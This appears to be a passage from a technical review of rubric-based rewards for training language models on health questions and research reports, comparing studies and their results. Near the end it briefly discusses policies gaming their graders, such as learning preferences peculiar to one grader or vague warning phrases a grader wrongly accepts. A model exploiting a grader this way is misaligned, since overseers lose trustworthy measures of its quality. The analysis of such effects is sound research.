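Yang and colleagues tried to write a single list of such habits for a whole field. They began with HealthBench's "health data tasks", a theme that includes writing clinical notes and interpreting laboratory results. It has 477 conversations, with an average of 10.5 physician-written criteria each. The researchers used an embedding model to turn each criterion into a vector, placing similar meanings close together, and then clustered the vectors. They inspected the groups, removed outliers and wrote one shared criterion for each remaining group. Two domain experts from their laboratory checked 500 pairs of original and shared criteria to see whether both tested the same thing.

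For example, one physician's criterion forbids invented patient details and another forbids invented laboratory results. Both became part of a shared criterion against making up any clinical information the user didn't report. Other shared criteria require the answer to identify contraindications, interpret test reports accurately, or seek missing information.

Some of the 29 criteria would be wrong for most conversations. One requires a combination of therapies, and another requires the layout of a SOAP note, a standard form of clinical record. So a language model rates each criterion's relevance to the conversation from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those above a fixed threshold, 11.5 on average. During training, an answer gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion that applies to it, and the program normalizes the total. All criteria count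 equally, so poor formatting can lower the score as much as a missed contraindication.

Yang and colleagues report that the selector agreed with the physicians' choice of criteria 83% of the time, with little variation between models and prompts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if about ten of the 29 criteria apply to a typical conversation, a selector that never chose any would agree about two-thirds of the time.

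Suppose that for the warfarin question, the selector keeps three of the 29 shared criteria: the answer identifies contraindications and offers an alternative, it suggests consulting a healthcare provider, and it contains unsafe advice (negative). Answer A, which recommends ibuprofen, scores 0 because it gains a point for suggesting a doctor's visit and loses one for unsafe advice. Answer B, which warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol, scores 1. If the grader doesn't realize that A is unsafe, both answers score 1. With the shared criterion, the grader knows to check for contraindications, but that criterion, unlike a per-question one, can't include the fact that ibuprofen and warfarin interact.

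### Results in and out of domain

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GRPO and tested them on held-out conversations from the same theme. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against the physicians' original criteria. The scores below are for the 8B policy, out of 100.

| Criteria used in training | Criteria per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 shared criteria | 29 | 5.1 |
| One generic criterion: follow the user's instructions | 1 | 27.8 |
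| Per-question criteria from GPT-4.1 | 7.8 | 32.1 |
| Shared criteria selected for the conversation | 11.5 | 34.5 |

The selected criteria beat the single generic criterion by 6.7 points and GPT-4.1's per-question rubrics by 2.4. Two other arms appear only in a chart. One used a generic list of HealthBench's five axes (accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following), and the selected criteria beat it. The other trained on the physicians' original criteria, and Yang and colleagues say it performed comparably to the selected criteria.

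The 2.4-point lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics is uncertain. Based on the noise estimate from DR Tulu's tests, a gap measured on all 477 conversations would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. The test used only the held-out conversations, so the standard deviation is higher, and the lead may be less than two standard deviations.

The shared criteria also had an advantage because they were based on HealthBench. They come from its physicians' criteria for the same theme, and apparently from all 477 conversations, including those held out for testing. GPT-4.1 wrote the per-question criteria from the user's prompt alone.

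The selected criteria were also in the policy's prompt during training, which can raise scores by itself. Adding the selected criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without further training, raised its context awareness score from 22.5 to 49.7 and its scores on the other four axes by 2 to 11 points. If the trained policies also had their criteria in the prompt at test time, some of the gain in the table could come from the prompt rather than the reward.

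Longer answers can't explain the result, because final answers from policies trained with the selected criteria averaged 364 tokens, compared with 425 for policies trained on the physicians' criteria, 601 for a baseline with fixed axes and 683 for the original model. In one example, a user asks for a SOAP note about a child's ear infection. The untrained 32B model adds possible examination findings the user never mentioned and scores −0.25. After training, it gives only the reported facts and scores 0.82.

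Yang and colleagues also tested out of domain, on HealthBench-Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of clinical scenarios that they translated into English. They report that the selected criteria again did better than the alternatives, including on CSEDB at both model sizes. CSEDB is the more convincing test because its criteria concern safety and effectiveness and come from a different source. HealthBench-Hard is a subset of HealthBench, so some of its conversations may have been in the training set unless the researchers removed them.

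Selecting criteria has the largest effect in the table. With all 29 criteria, the 8B policy scored 5.1, far below the policy trained on a single generic criterion. The longer prompt may explain part of this low score, since GPT-5, without any training, scored 48.6 with all 29 criteria in its prompt and 59.7 with the selected ones. A longer, more detailed list therefore won't reliably fix a poor generic rubric, because criteria that fit only some questions give the wrong reward on the others.

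### Criteria for a field

Health-SCORE suggests keeping a fixed pool of criteria for one field and applying only the relevant ones to each question, as a middle option between a generic list and a new rubric for every question. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a similar design for personal health assistants, with expert-approved yes-or-no criteria arranged in a tree.

*ClinAlign* comes closer to per-question rubrics. Lyu, Wang and colleagues collected 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers, and had physicians choose the better one. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question, and physicians corrected it. The researchers then grouped the corrected criteria and, again with physicians, condensed them into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, looks up the matching principles and turns them into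 7 to 20 concrete criteria.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 7,034 questions with each kind of rubric, using Qwen3-32B as the grader. The LLMEval-Med score below is the mean of the three parts they report, and the Arena-Hard score is for difficult general prompts.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 51.7 | 15.0 |
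| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 59.0 | 34.9 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 61.2 | 39.7 |
| Criteria from shared principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 58.5 | 37.0 |

On HealthBench, criteria from the shared principles matched the physicians' corrected rubrics and scored 4.2 points above GPT-5.1's drafts. On LLMEval-Med, however, they scored slightly below the drafts and 2.7 points below the corrected rubrics. Condensing the physicians' work may have kept the general habits that HealthBench rewards but lost some of the medical detail that LLMEval-Med tests.

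The main advantage of shared principles is that they extend cheaply to new questions. Physician review of the original 7,034 rubrics cost about $15,000 and took 632 hours. Using the principles, the researchers added 16,872 questions without further review, and scores rose to 52.9 on HealthBench, 62.4 on LLMEval-Med and 41.2 on Arena-Hard, all higher than with the corrected rubrics alone. Some of that gain comes from having more questions, but writing physician-approved rubrics for all of them would have cost far more.

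### Why ARES and Rubrics as Rewards disagree

On HealthBench, per-question rubrics scored 17.2 points higher than the fixed list in *Rubrics as Rewards* but 4.5 points lower in *ARES*. Both studies also trained a policy with a judge that had no criteria, so the table gives each reward's HealthBench score relative to that judge.

| Reward | *Rubrics as Rewards* | *ARES* |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | −13.0 | +1.5 |
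| Per-question rubric | +4.2 | −3.0 |
| Reference answer | +3.4 | +5.7 |

The two results differ by 21.7 points. About two-thirds of the difference (14.5 points) comes from the generic rubric doing better in *ARES* than in *Health-SCORE*, and the other third (7.2 points) from the per-question rubric doing worse. This split is rough because the studies used different models and perhaps different judges.

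The quality of the generic list most likely explains the larger part. The list in *Rubrics as Rewards* gave a quarter of its reward for conciseness, which isn't among the published examples from the *ARES* list. In the Health-SCORE experiments, two fixed lists produced scores 22.7 points apart with the same policy and training questions. But a criterion against long answers isn't always harmful. Health-SCORE has one among its 29 criteria, and policies trained with the selected criteria scored well with short answers.

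The starting model and the grader may have contributed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.7 on HealthBench before training, while Qwen3-4B-Base reached 35.0 with continued pretraining alone, so the Qwen3 model had much less to learn about answering health questions. A better grader also applies a general criterion such as accuracy more effectively, because it detects more errors. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 HealthBench verdicts, compared with 76.4% for Qwen3-4B. But a weak starting model and grader can't alone explain why the fixed list failed in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because the same pair did much better with no criteria.

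Both studies used HealthBench, so its tendency to reward broad coverage can't explain the disagreement alone either, though it may matter in combination with the training questions. Gunjal and colleagues trained only on medical questions, so the policy learned some medicine even from narrow factual criteria. In *ARES*, six out of seven questions were about other subjects. A policy learns little about health from criteria on economics or travel, but it can learn from any field to give complete answers, which HealthBench rewards.

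A direct test would train the same model with the same grader on the roughly 14,000 medical questions in *ARES*, in four separate runs with different criteria: the fixed list from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the *ARES* generic list, criteria selected from Health-SCORE's 29, and the question-specific rubrics. If the first list failed again while the second did well, the wording of the first list would explain the failure. If both did well, the earlier failure would more likely be due to the model or the grader.

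## Research reports: better-informed rubrics for each question

Better-informed rubrics should matter more for research reports than for health answers, because a report depends more on facts that are in neither the question nor a generic rubric. A health answer can earn many of HealthBench's points through general habits, such as asking for missing details. In DR Tulu, however, giving the rubric writer the results of one search raised the average score across four benchmarks by only 1.1 points over rubrics written without search. In 2026, several groups tried more ambitious ways of making per-question rubrics for research agents.

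### A rubric writer trained on expert preferences

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human judgments of reports to teach a model to write rubrics. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, judged 5,651 pairs of reports, with three annotators per pair. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, so the choice was often hard. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

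The rubric writer is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria from the question alone, so its rubrics are closed-book. GRPO then trains it with a reward of +1 if its rubric gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if not. A judge model awards up to 4 more points for a coherent and complete rubric, and a rubric in an invalid format loses a point.

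Lv and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs that the writer had not seen in training:

| How the better report is chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Generic rubric written by people | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 rates each report, no rubric | 60.3 |
| Per-question rubrics from GPT-5 | 60.8 |
| Per-question rubrics from Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 58.5 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6 |
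| The same model, GRPO with the judge's reward only | 61.5 |
| The same model, GRPO with the preference reward only | 64.8 |
| The same model, GRPO with both rewards | 65.7 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 574 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about two points. GPT-5's rubrics beat the generic rubric by 12.0 points, but GPT-5 did almost as well with no rubric. Direct-Likert had a similar advantage over the fixed list in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The generic rubric gave the preferred reports slightly higher scores on average, so some of its errors may be ties, which the accuracy formula counts as wrong.

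Training with both rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 7.1 points, to 4.9 points above GPT-5's. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between two annotators as a practical upper bound on accuracy, which would leave little room for improvement. The real upper bound is higher because the test labels are majority votes of three annotators, which are less noisy than one person's choice.

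### Generic, GPT-5 and trained rubrics on one research agent

The researchers then used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch, the open research agent that DR Tulu used as a baseline. In every arm below, the agent keeps a memory, a plan and a draft report, and updates all three as it reads search results. The scores below are for DRB.

| Rubrics used in training | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction-following | Readability | Overall |
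|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 38.9 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| Generic, written by people | 40.5 | 39.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Per-question, from GPT-5 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| Per-question, from the fine-tuned writer | 40.5 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| Per-question, from the writer trained with GRPO | 48.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

Replacing the generic rubric with GPT-5's per-question rubrics raised the overall score by 0.5 points, well within the test noise estimated for DRB. Readability rose the most, by 1.1 points, and depth fell by 0.1.

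The rubric writer trained with GRPO added another 5.9 points to the overall score, with gains of 8.4 in depth and 7.2 in comprehensiveness. DRB's formula compresses differences, so the 5.9-point gain corresponds to a larger change in the reports' raw scores, from about 77% of the reference report's score to about 97%. The fine-tuned writer is a well-matched control because it started from the same Qwen model and saw the same input as the GRPO writer. It learned to copy GPT-5's rubrics, and the agent trained with its rubrics scored the same as the one trained with GPT-5's own.

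Such a large gain is surprising given the modest improvement in rubric accuracy. Replacing the generic rubric with GPT-5's raised accuracy by 12.0 points and the agent's score by 0.5. Replacing GPT-5's rubrics with the trained writer's raised accuracy by only 4.9 points but the agent's score by 5.9. One possible reason is that the agent trained on the same questions as the rubric writer. The writer had already learned which criteria picked out the experts' preferred report on those questions, so its rubrics may have been more accurate there than on the held-out questions.

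The experts were also instructed to judge whether reports met the information need and how useful, complete and coherent they were, which overlaps with DRB's four headings. A rubric writer trained on those judgments may learn to reward what DRB measures, and Lv and colleagues tested the agents only on DRB. They also appear to have trained each agent only once. A 5.9-point gap is too large to be test noise, but repeated runs and a second benchmark would make the evidence much stronger.

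### Collecting the evidence before writing the question

*DEEPRUBRIC* describes a way to put much more evidence into a rubric. Other methods start with a question and try to work out what a good answer needs. Here the order is reversed:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, starts from a topic and splits it into narrower sub-questions, retrieving documents from Wikipedia or scientific papers for each. The resulting tree has about 54 sub-questions on three levels below the topic.
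2. The model selects about five of the narrowest sub-questions, combines them into one research question, and writes about seven criteria from the documents behind them.
3. GPT-5.1 checks whether the criteria match the question and have support in the documents, then keeps, revises or drops the pair.

Suppose the topic is desalination. The tree might branch into energy use, cost and waste, and the waste branch might split into the effects of brine on seagrass and ways to dilute the brine. The final question could ask how a coastal city should weigh desalination against recycling wastewater. One criterion could require the answer to state the energy needed per cubic metre of water, because a retrieved document gives that figure.

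GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the question-rubric pairs, most often because the two didn't match, even though both came from the same tree. The final set has 9,064 pairs. About 58% of the criteria concern facts, and the training grader receives the supporting evidence for each of those.

To test the rubrics separately from the questions, the researchers kept the questions, search tools and other rewards fixed and trained for 75 steps with different rubrics:

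| Rubrics | SQAv2 | ResearchQA | DRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| Search-based | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |

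The full method beat closed-book rubrics by 2.3 points and search-based ones by 3.8. But those rubrics apparently had no revision step, so the unrevised tree is the fairer comparison, and it led closed-book rubrics by only 0.8 points. The ResearchQA test used 200 questions and the DRB test 50, so the noise estimate from DR Tulu implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points for a gap between these averages, and the 0.8-point lead could easily be chance. Revision added about 1.4 points whether GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 did it, so GPT-5.1's greater ability doesn't explain the gain.

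Training with closed-book rubrics raised the score 4.0 points above the SFT checkpoint, compared with 6.3 points for the full method. The rewards for format, citations and searching probably contributed to both gains, since together they make up half of the reward in every arm.

The search-based arm may have done badly because each question combines several narrow sub-questions, and a single search for the whole question is unlikely to find documents on all of them. A rubric based on the results could then overemphasize one part. DR Tulu's questions didn't come from trees, which may be why a single search helped in that paper but made results worse here.

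*DEEPRUBRIC* also tests the rubrics without further training, by changing three to five facts, such as a date or a name, in each of 750 reports. Graders preferred the original 93.9% of the time with the evidence-tree rubric and 86.8% of the time with a search-based one. This is good evidence that the tree rubrics detect more factual errors, but the test favours them because the reports came from DeepRubric-8B. That model was trained to satisfy the tree rubrics, so its reports probably contain many of the facts that those rubrics check. The test also has no closed-book arm.

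### Does DeepRubric train more efficiently than DR Tulu?

The main claim for DeepRubric is efficiency. The final model matches a DR Tulu checkpoint on the average of SQAv2, ResearchQA and DRB after far less training. Apart from the base model, most conditions differed:

| | DeepRubric-8B | DR Tulu-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Examples for fine-tuning | 200 | About 16,000 |
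| Average at the SFT checkpoint | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| Training questions | Generated from documents | From existing collections |
| Search during training | Stored documents | Live web |
| Training grader | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Reinforcement learning steps | 140 | 1,900 |
| Answers sampled | 71,680 | 486,400 |
| GPU-hours for reinforcement learning | 750 (A100) | 9,700 (H100) |
| Estimated total cost | $1,700 | At least $30,000 |
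| Final average | 68.3 | 68.2 |

DeepRubric and DR Tulu used different prompts and starting checkpoints. DeepRubric's SFT checkpoint scored 7.2 points higher than DR Tulu's on SQAv2, mainly because it already cited sources better. It therefore had less room to improve through reinforcement learning, since better citations account for most of DR Tulu's later gain on that benchmark.

Some of the saving in GPU-hours comes from searching stored documents rather than waiting for the web. The researchers acknowledge this and point instead to the number of sampled answers, which was 6.8 times lower. They attribute that reduction to the whole construction method, including the questions it generates.

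The rubrics can't explain all of DeepRubric's speed, though. With closed-book rubrics, which contained no evidence, the same system gained 4.0 points from 38,400 sampled answers, while DR Tulu gained 6.6 points from 256,000 in its first 1,000 steps. The closed-book arm therefore gained about four times as many points per answer. Early gains usually come more easily, which exaggerates the difference, but the questions, the grader and the reward weighting probably explain much of DeepRubric's speed.

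The comparison also did not use the final DR Tulu checkpoint, Shao and colleagues' 4,000-step model, which averages about 70 on the same three benchmarks. DeepRubric reached 69.4 with twice as many questions and 280 training steps. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human evaluators preferred DeepRubric's report 12 times and DR Tulu's 8 times, with 10 ties, a difference too small to show which model is better.

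Still, DeepRubric performs close to DR Tulu with rubrics that never change during training, so it doesn't need a rubric writer that reads new answers at every step. This fits the idea that a more thorough search before training could supply much of what DR Tulu's evolving criteria add.

### Letting a research agent prepare the rubric

Mei and colleagues treat writing a rubric as a research task. For each question, a model runs up to ten rounds of searches for the facts a good answer needs and the mistakes it should avoid, then turns its findings into yes-or-no criteria. The main ablation varies only the source of the rubrics, except that later self-written rounds also involve extra training. "Supplied with the questions" refers to rubrics that came with the training datasets. The policy is again an 8B Qwen3 model.

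| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DRB | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Supplied with the questions | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5, after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini, after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself, round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| The policy itself, round 2 | 72.4 | 38.3 | 56.5 |
| The policy itself, round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

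GPT-5's researched rubrics led the supplied ones by 0.5 points on ResearchQA and 0.4 on DRB, although the two kinds look very different. A numerical threshold appears in 96% of GPT-5's rubrics and 2% of the supplied ones. Mei and colleagues call this measure "verifiable", but it only detects comparison signs followed by digits. Their instructions to the rubric writer include such a threshold as an example, so the prompt partly explains the high share. The supplied rubrics had an advantage, because some came from the same dataset as the ResearchQA test.

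The choice of model to write the rubrics made more difference. In the first round, the 8B model used the same research software as GPT-5, but its rubrics left scores on ResearchQA and DRB almost unchanged from the SFT checkpoint. GPT-5's rubrics led to scores 3.5 and 3.8 points higher. Access to search is evidently not enough if the model writing the rubrics can't judge what it finds.

One first-round rubric rewarded a potentially dangerous mistake, even though its writer had searched first. A neurologist had asked about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, and the rubric gave credit for recommending that warfarin overlap with one of the newer blood thinners. Standard practice is to switch without an overlap. The second-round rubric replaced the claim with correct dosing rules.

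The extra training doesn't seem to explain the third-round results. When Mei and colleagues restarted each round from the SFT checkpoint, the third-round scores were nearly the same.

They also varied the length of the first-round rubrics. The average score over three search benchmarks was 48.7 with 5 to 8 criteria, 45.4 with 15 to 25, and 50.6 with 40 to 50. The researchers describe a steady improvement with length, but these scores don't rise steadily. On tests of expert reasoning, the shortest rubrics led to the best scores, so adding detail doesn't reliably help.

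The ablation can't show how much the research itself contributes, because it has no arm in which GPT-5 writes the rubrics from memory.

### Criteria for each stage of research

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies evolving rubrics to the research process as well as the final answer. Its agent works in four stages: planning, research, review and answering. At each training step, a judge compares eight attempts at a question and writes separate criteria for each stage.

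The closest thing to a rubric ablation starts two runs from the same checkpoint and trains each for 600 steps, one with criteria for the answer only and the other with criteria for every stage. The run with stagewise criteria had the higher average. But the method of assigning credit changed too. With stagewise criteria, the reward for the planning text is

$$G_{\text{plan}}=R_{\text{plan}}+0.4\,R_{\text{research}}+0.6\,R_{\text{review}}+0.8\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

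where each *R* is the judge's score for a stage. In the other run, the answer's score rewards all the text equally. The gain could therefore come from the additional criteria or from more precise credit. To separate them, Li and colleagues could add the stage scores into a single reward for the whole attempt.

Their final model's lead over DR Tulu isn't conclusive either. The model averaged 55.5 over four benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps. But its SFT checkpoint was already 3.2 points ahead of DR Tulu's, so it gained less from reinforcement learning.

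### Specificity, evidence and the rubric writer

DRB appears in all the experiments that isolate a change in the rubric. The protocols differ, so small differences between studies mean little, but the changes can be set side by side:

| Change in the rubric | Experiment | Change in DRB score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic to closed-book per-question | Lv and colleagues | +0.5 |
| Generic to closed-book per-question | Shao and colleagues | +0.1 |
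| Closed-book to search-based | Shao and colleagues | +1.7 |
| Closed-book to search-based | *DEEPRUBRIC* | −3.4 |
| Closed-book to unrevised evidence tree | *DEEPRUBRIC* | −0.8 |
| 8B writer to GPT-5, both with search | Mei and colleagues | +3.8 |
| Fine-tuned writer to one trained with GRPO | Lv and colleagues | +5.9 |

Making rubrics specific to each question explains very little of the gains on DRB by itself, and retrieved evidence has no consistent effect there. The two largest improvements come from using a better rubric writer. In the larger of the two, both writers saw only the question, so retrieved documents can't explain the difference. The trained writer did have additional information from thousands of expert judgments about which reports are better.

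Evidence looks more useful on ResearchQA, where many criteria come from survey articles. Search-based rubrics beat closed-book ones by 0.3 points in DR Tulu and 1.7 in DeepRubric, and the unrevised evidence tree led by 2.8. Facts in the rubric seem to help most when the test also requires facts, while DRB scores depend more on how well a report selects and organizes them.

No experiment has yet combined the two approaches. A test could train two rubric writers on expert preferences, giving only one of them retrieved documents, and then train the same agent separately with each writer's rubrics. Comparing the results would show whether the documents still help once the writer has learned what experts value.

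## When one model family writes, grades and judges

On research reports, a better rubric writer seems to help more than retrieved evidence does. In many of these experiments, though, the model writing the rubrics comes from the same company as the training grader or the benchmark judge. The overlap is greatest in DR Tulu's ResearchQA scores. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the initial training rubrics and graded the answers in training. It also wrote the benchmark's criteria and judged the finished policy on them. A policy could do well on ResearchQA by learning what GPT-4.1-mini scores highly, even if a human reader saw no improvement.

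### Who filled each role

The policy is a Qwen model in all six studies.

| Study | Rubric writer | Training grader | Benchmark judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o (medicine), o3-mini (science) | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini for HealthBench; a program, with GPT-4o as backup, for GPQA-Diamond |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and verifier programs | Rules for IFEval; mostly models elsewhere |
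| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini before training, GPT-4.1 during it | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 for HealthBench, GPT-4.1-mini for ResearchQA, Gemini 2.5 models for SQAv2 and DRB |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3 (8B or 14B) | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | People, with o3-mini adding criteria | GPT-4.1-mini | Models, except for GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K |
| *ARES* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | Models for HealthBench and WritingBench; programs for IFEval and coding |

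Guan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family to reduce coupling between training scores and test scores. But during training, Qwen3 writes both the answers and the criteria, and checks whether the criteria are valid. A Qwen model also grades a Qwen policy in *ARES* and in the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues.

### How overlap can raise a score

If the training rubrics and the benchmark criteria favor the same content, training teaches the policy to include it. Suppose GPT models tend to write rubrics that require every research answer to discuss limitations. GPT-written rubrics would then reward that discussion in training, and a benchmark with GPT-written criteria would reward it again in testing. The policy would gain points for a passage that many readers would skip. This can happen mainly on benchmarks where a model decides what counts, such as ResearchQA,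 SQAv2 and DRB. It is less likely on HealthBench, where the judge applies criteria that physicians wrote.

The training grader and the judge can also make the same mistakes. A grader might accept "ask your doctor about interactions" as a warning that ibuprofen and warfarin cause bleeding. The policy then learns to use the vague phrase, and a judge with the same weakness gives it credit in the test, where a different judge might not. Shao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without first fine-tuning it on examples. That policy earned a higher training reward than the one that started from the SFT checkpoint, but did much worse on the benchmarks. One of their explanations is that a policy can learn preferences that are peculiar to GPT-4.1-mini and not shared by the benchmark judges. The problem would have been harder to notice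 if GPT-4.1-mini had judged every benchmark.

Finally, a grader may favour text that resembles its own. The policies in the table are all Qwen models, so no GPT model grades its own answers, but training can make a policy's text resemble another family's. DR Tulu's policy was first trained to imitate thousands of worked examples, many of them from GPT-5. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites earlier evidence that judges can favour models trained on data the judge generated.

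### When overlap cancels between arms

An ablation compares two arms, so inflation distorts the result only if one arm receives more of it. Let an arm's measured score *S* be its true quality *q* plus the inflation *b* that comes from overlap. The measured gap is then

$$S_1-S_0=(q_1-q_0)+(b_1-b_0)$$

Suppose per-question rubrics produce a policy with a true quality of 52, and a generic rubric produces one with 50. If overlap adds 4 points to each, the scores are 56 and 54, and the two-point gap is correct. If it adds 6 points to the first and 3 to the second, the gap grows to 5 points, 3 of which come from the overlap.

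DRB's Gemini judge may favour the reference report, which also comes from a Gemini system. If it does, every policy scores too low by roughly the same amount, so the bias probably cancels when policies are compared.

This inflation doesn't cancel out in comparisons with models outside the experiment. The training grader never rewarded the untrained model or another developer's system, so their scores contain little of it. Overlap can therefore exaggerate the total gain from reinforcement learning without distorting the comparison between two kinds of rubric.

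Scores are likely to be inflated unequally when the overlapping model is used in only one arm. In DR Tulu, the generic criteria came from the evaluation of an earlier research agent, whereas GPT-4.1-mini wrote the per-question rubrics. If meeting GPT-4.1-mini's standards for a good answer helps on ResearchQA, only the per-question arms learn those standards from their criteria. Evolving rubrics widen the difference, because GPT-4.1, which is also the HealthBench judge, adds criteria throughout training in that arm but is never used in the static arm.

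Vague criteria can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. "Each section should be discussed thoroughly" doesn't define "thoroughly", so the reward depends more on the grader's own preferences than it would under a criterion that names a fact. If a similar model judges the test, the generic arm may gain more from these shared preferences than the per-question arm does.

DR Tulu offers a rough check, because GPT models judge two of its benchmarks and Gemini models judge the other two. If overlap with GPT inflated the advantage of one kind of rubric, that advantage should be larger on the GPT-judged benchmarks. The table averages the differences between arms over each pair of benchmarks.

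| Comparison in DR Tulu | HealthBench and ResearchQA (GPT judges) | SQAv2 and DRB (Gemini judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book over generic | +0.20 | +1.35 |
| Search-based over generic | +1.90 | +2.00 |
| Search-based over closed-book | +1.70 | +0.65 |
| Evolving over static, 650 steps | +0.25 | +1.45 |

The advantage is larger with Gemini judges in three of the four rows. The exception compares search-based with closed-book rubrics, where overlap should matter least because GPT-4.1-mini presumably wrote both. Based on the earlier estimates of test noise, the difference between the two columns has a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points, so no single row is conclusive. The benchmarks also differ in subject as well as judge. Still, these results don't suggest that GPT judges exaggerated the advantage of per-question or evolving rubrics.

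The changes from the SFT checkpoint support the same conclusion. All three static arms gained most on SQAv2, which has a Gemini judge, while five of their six scores from GPT judges fell. A preference shared by GPT models can't explain that pattern. The citation reward is a more plausible explanation.

### Self-preference when the criteria are explicit

Shao and colleagues list lower susceptibility to judge bias among the advantages of rubrics, since concrete criteria leave less to opinion. Pombal and colleagues tested how far this holds. Twelve models from five families answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers, criterion by criterion. For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

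$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share wrongly passed, judge's own answers}}{\text{share wrongly passed, unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone also gets a ratio of 1.

Two of the three test sets have criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts are known. On IFEval, which has rules such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming test where each criterion is a unit test that the code must pass. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. But it judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so the ratio compares small error rates.

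A model that programs well may make mistakes that are harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with enough of its failures to calculate one, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

The results on HealthBench are more mixed. Six judges were significantly easier on their own answers, with GPT-5 highest at 1.54, but four were significantly harder on theirs. HealthBench has no known correct verdicts for these answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five of the judges, not including GPT-5, as the reference. Each judge on that panel pulls the reference towards its own opinion, which hides part of its self-preference.

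Once each judge's general leniency is corrected for, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher on HealthBench than the panel did. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored itself 10.9 points higher, and it also overrated the two larger models in its family by 5.8 and 8.5. But GPT-5 underrated GPT-OSS-120B, the other OpenAI model, by 1.5 points, and GPT-OSS-120B underrated GPT-5 by 2.0, so coming from the same company is evidently a poor guide to whether two models share a bias.

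The figures most relevant to the experiments in the table of roles are those for OpenAI models judging Qwen's answers. GPT-OSS-120B was within 0.4 points of the panel for all three Qwen models, and GPT-5 ranged from 2.3 points below the panel to 1.1 above it. Neither judge generally favored or disfavored Qwen's text. However, these were ordinary Qwen models, and a GPT judge may treat a policy quite differently after thousands of training steps with a GPT grader. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make policies exploit rewards faster during training, but they didn't train any policies.

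Self-preference also varies with the kind of criterion. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and it was comparatively low for those about following instructions. It affected negative criteria more than positive ones. If the same pattern holds in training, self-preference would affect a generic rubric about clarity and tone more than a list of facts, and the negative criteria in an evolving rubric more than the positive ones.

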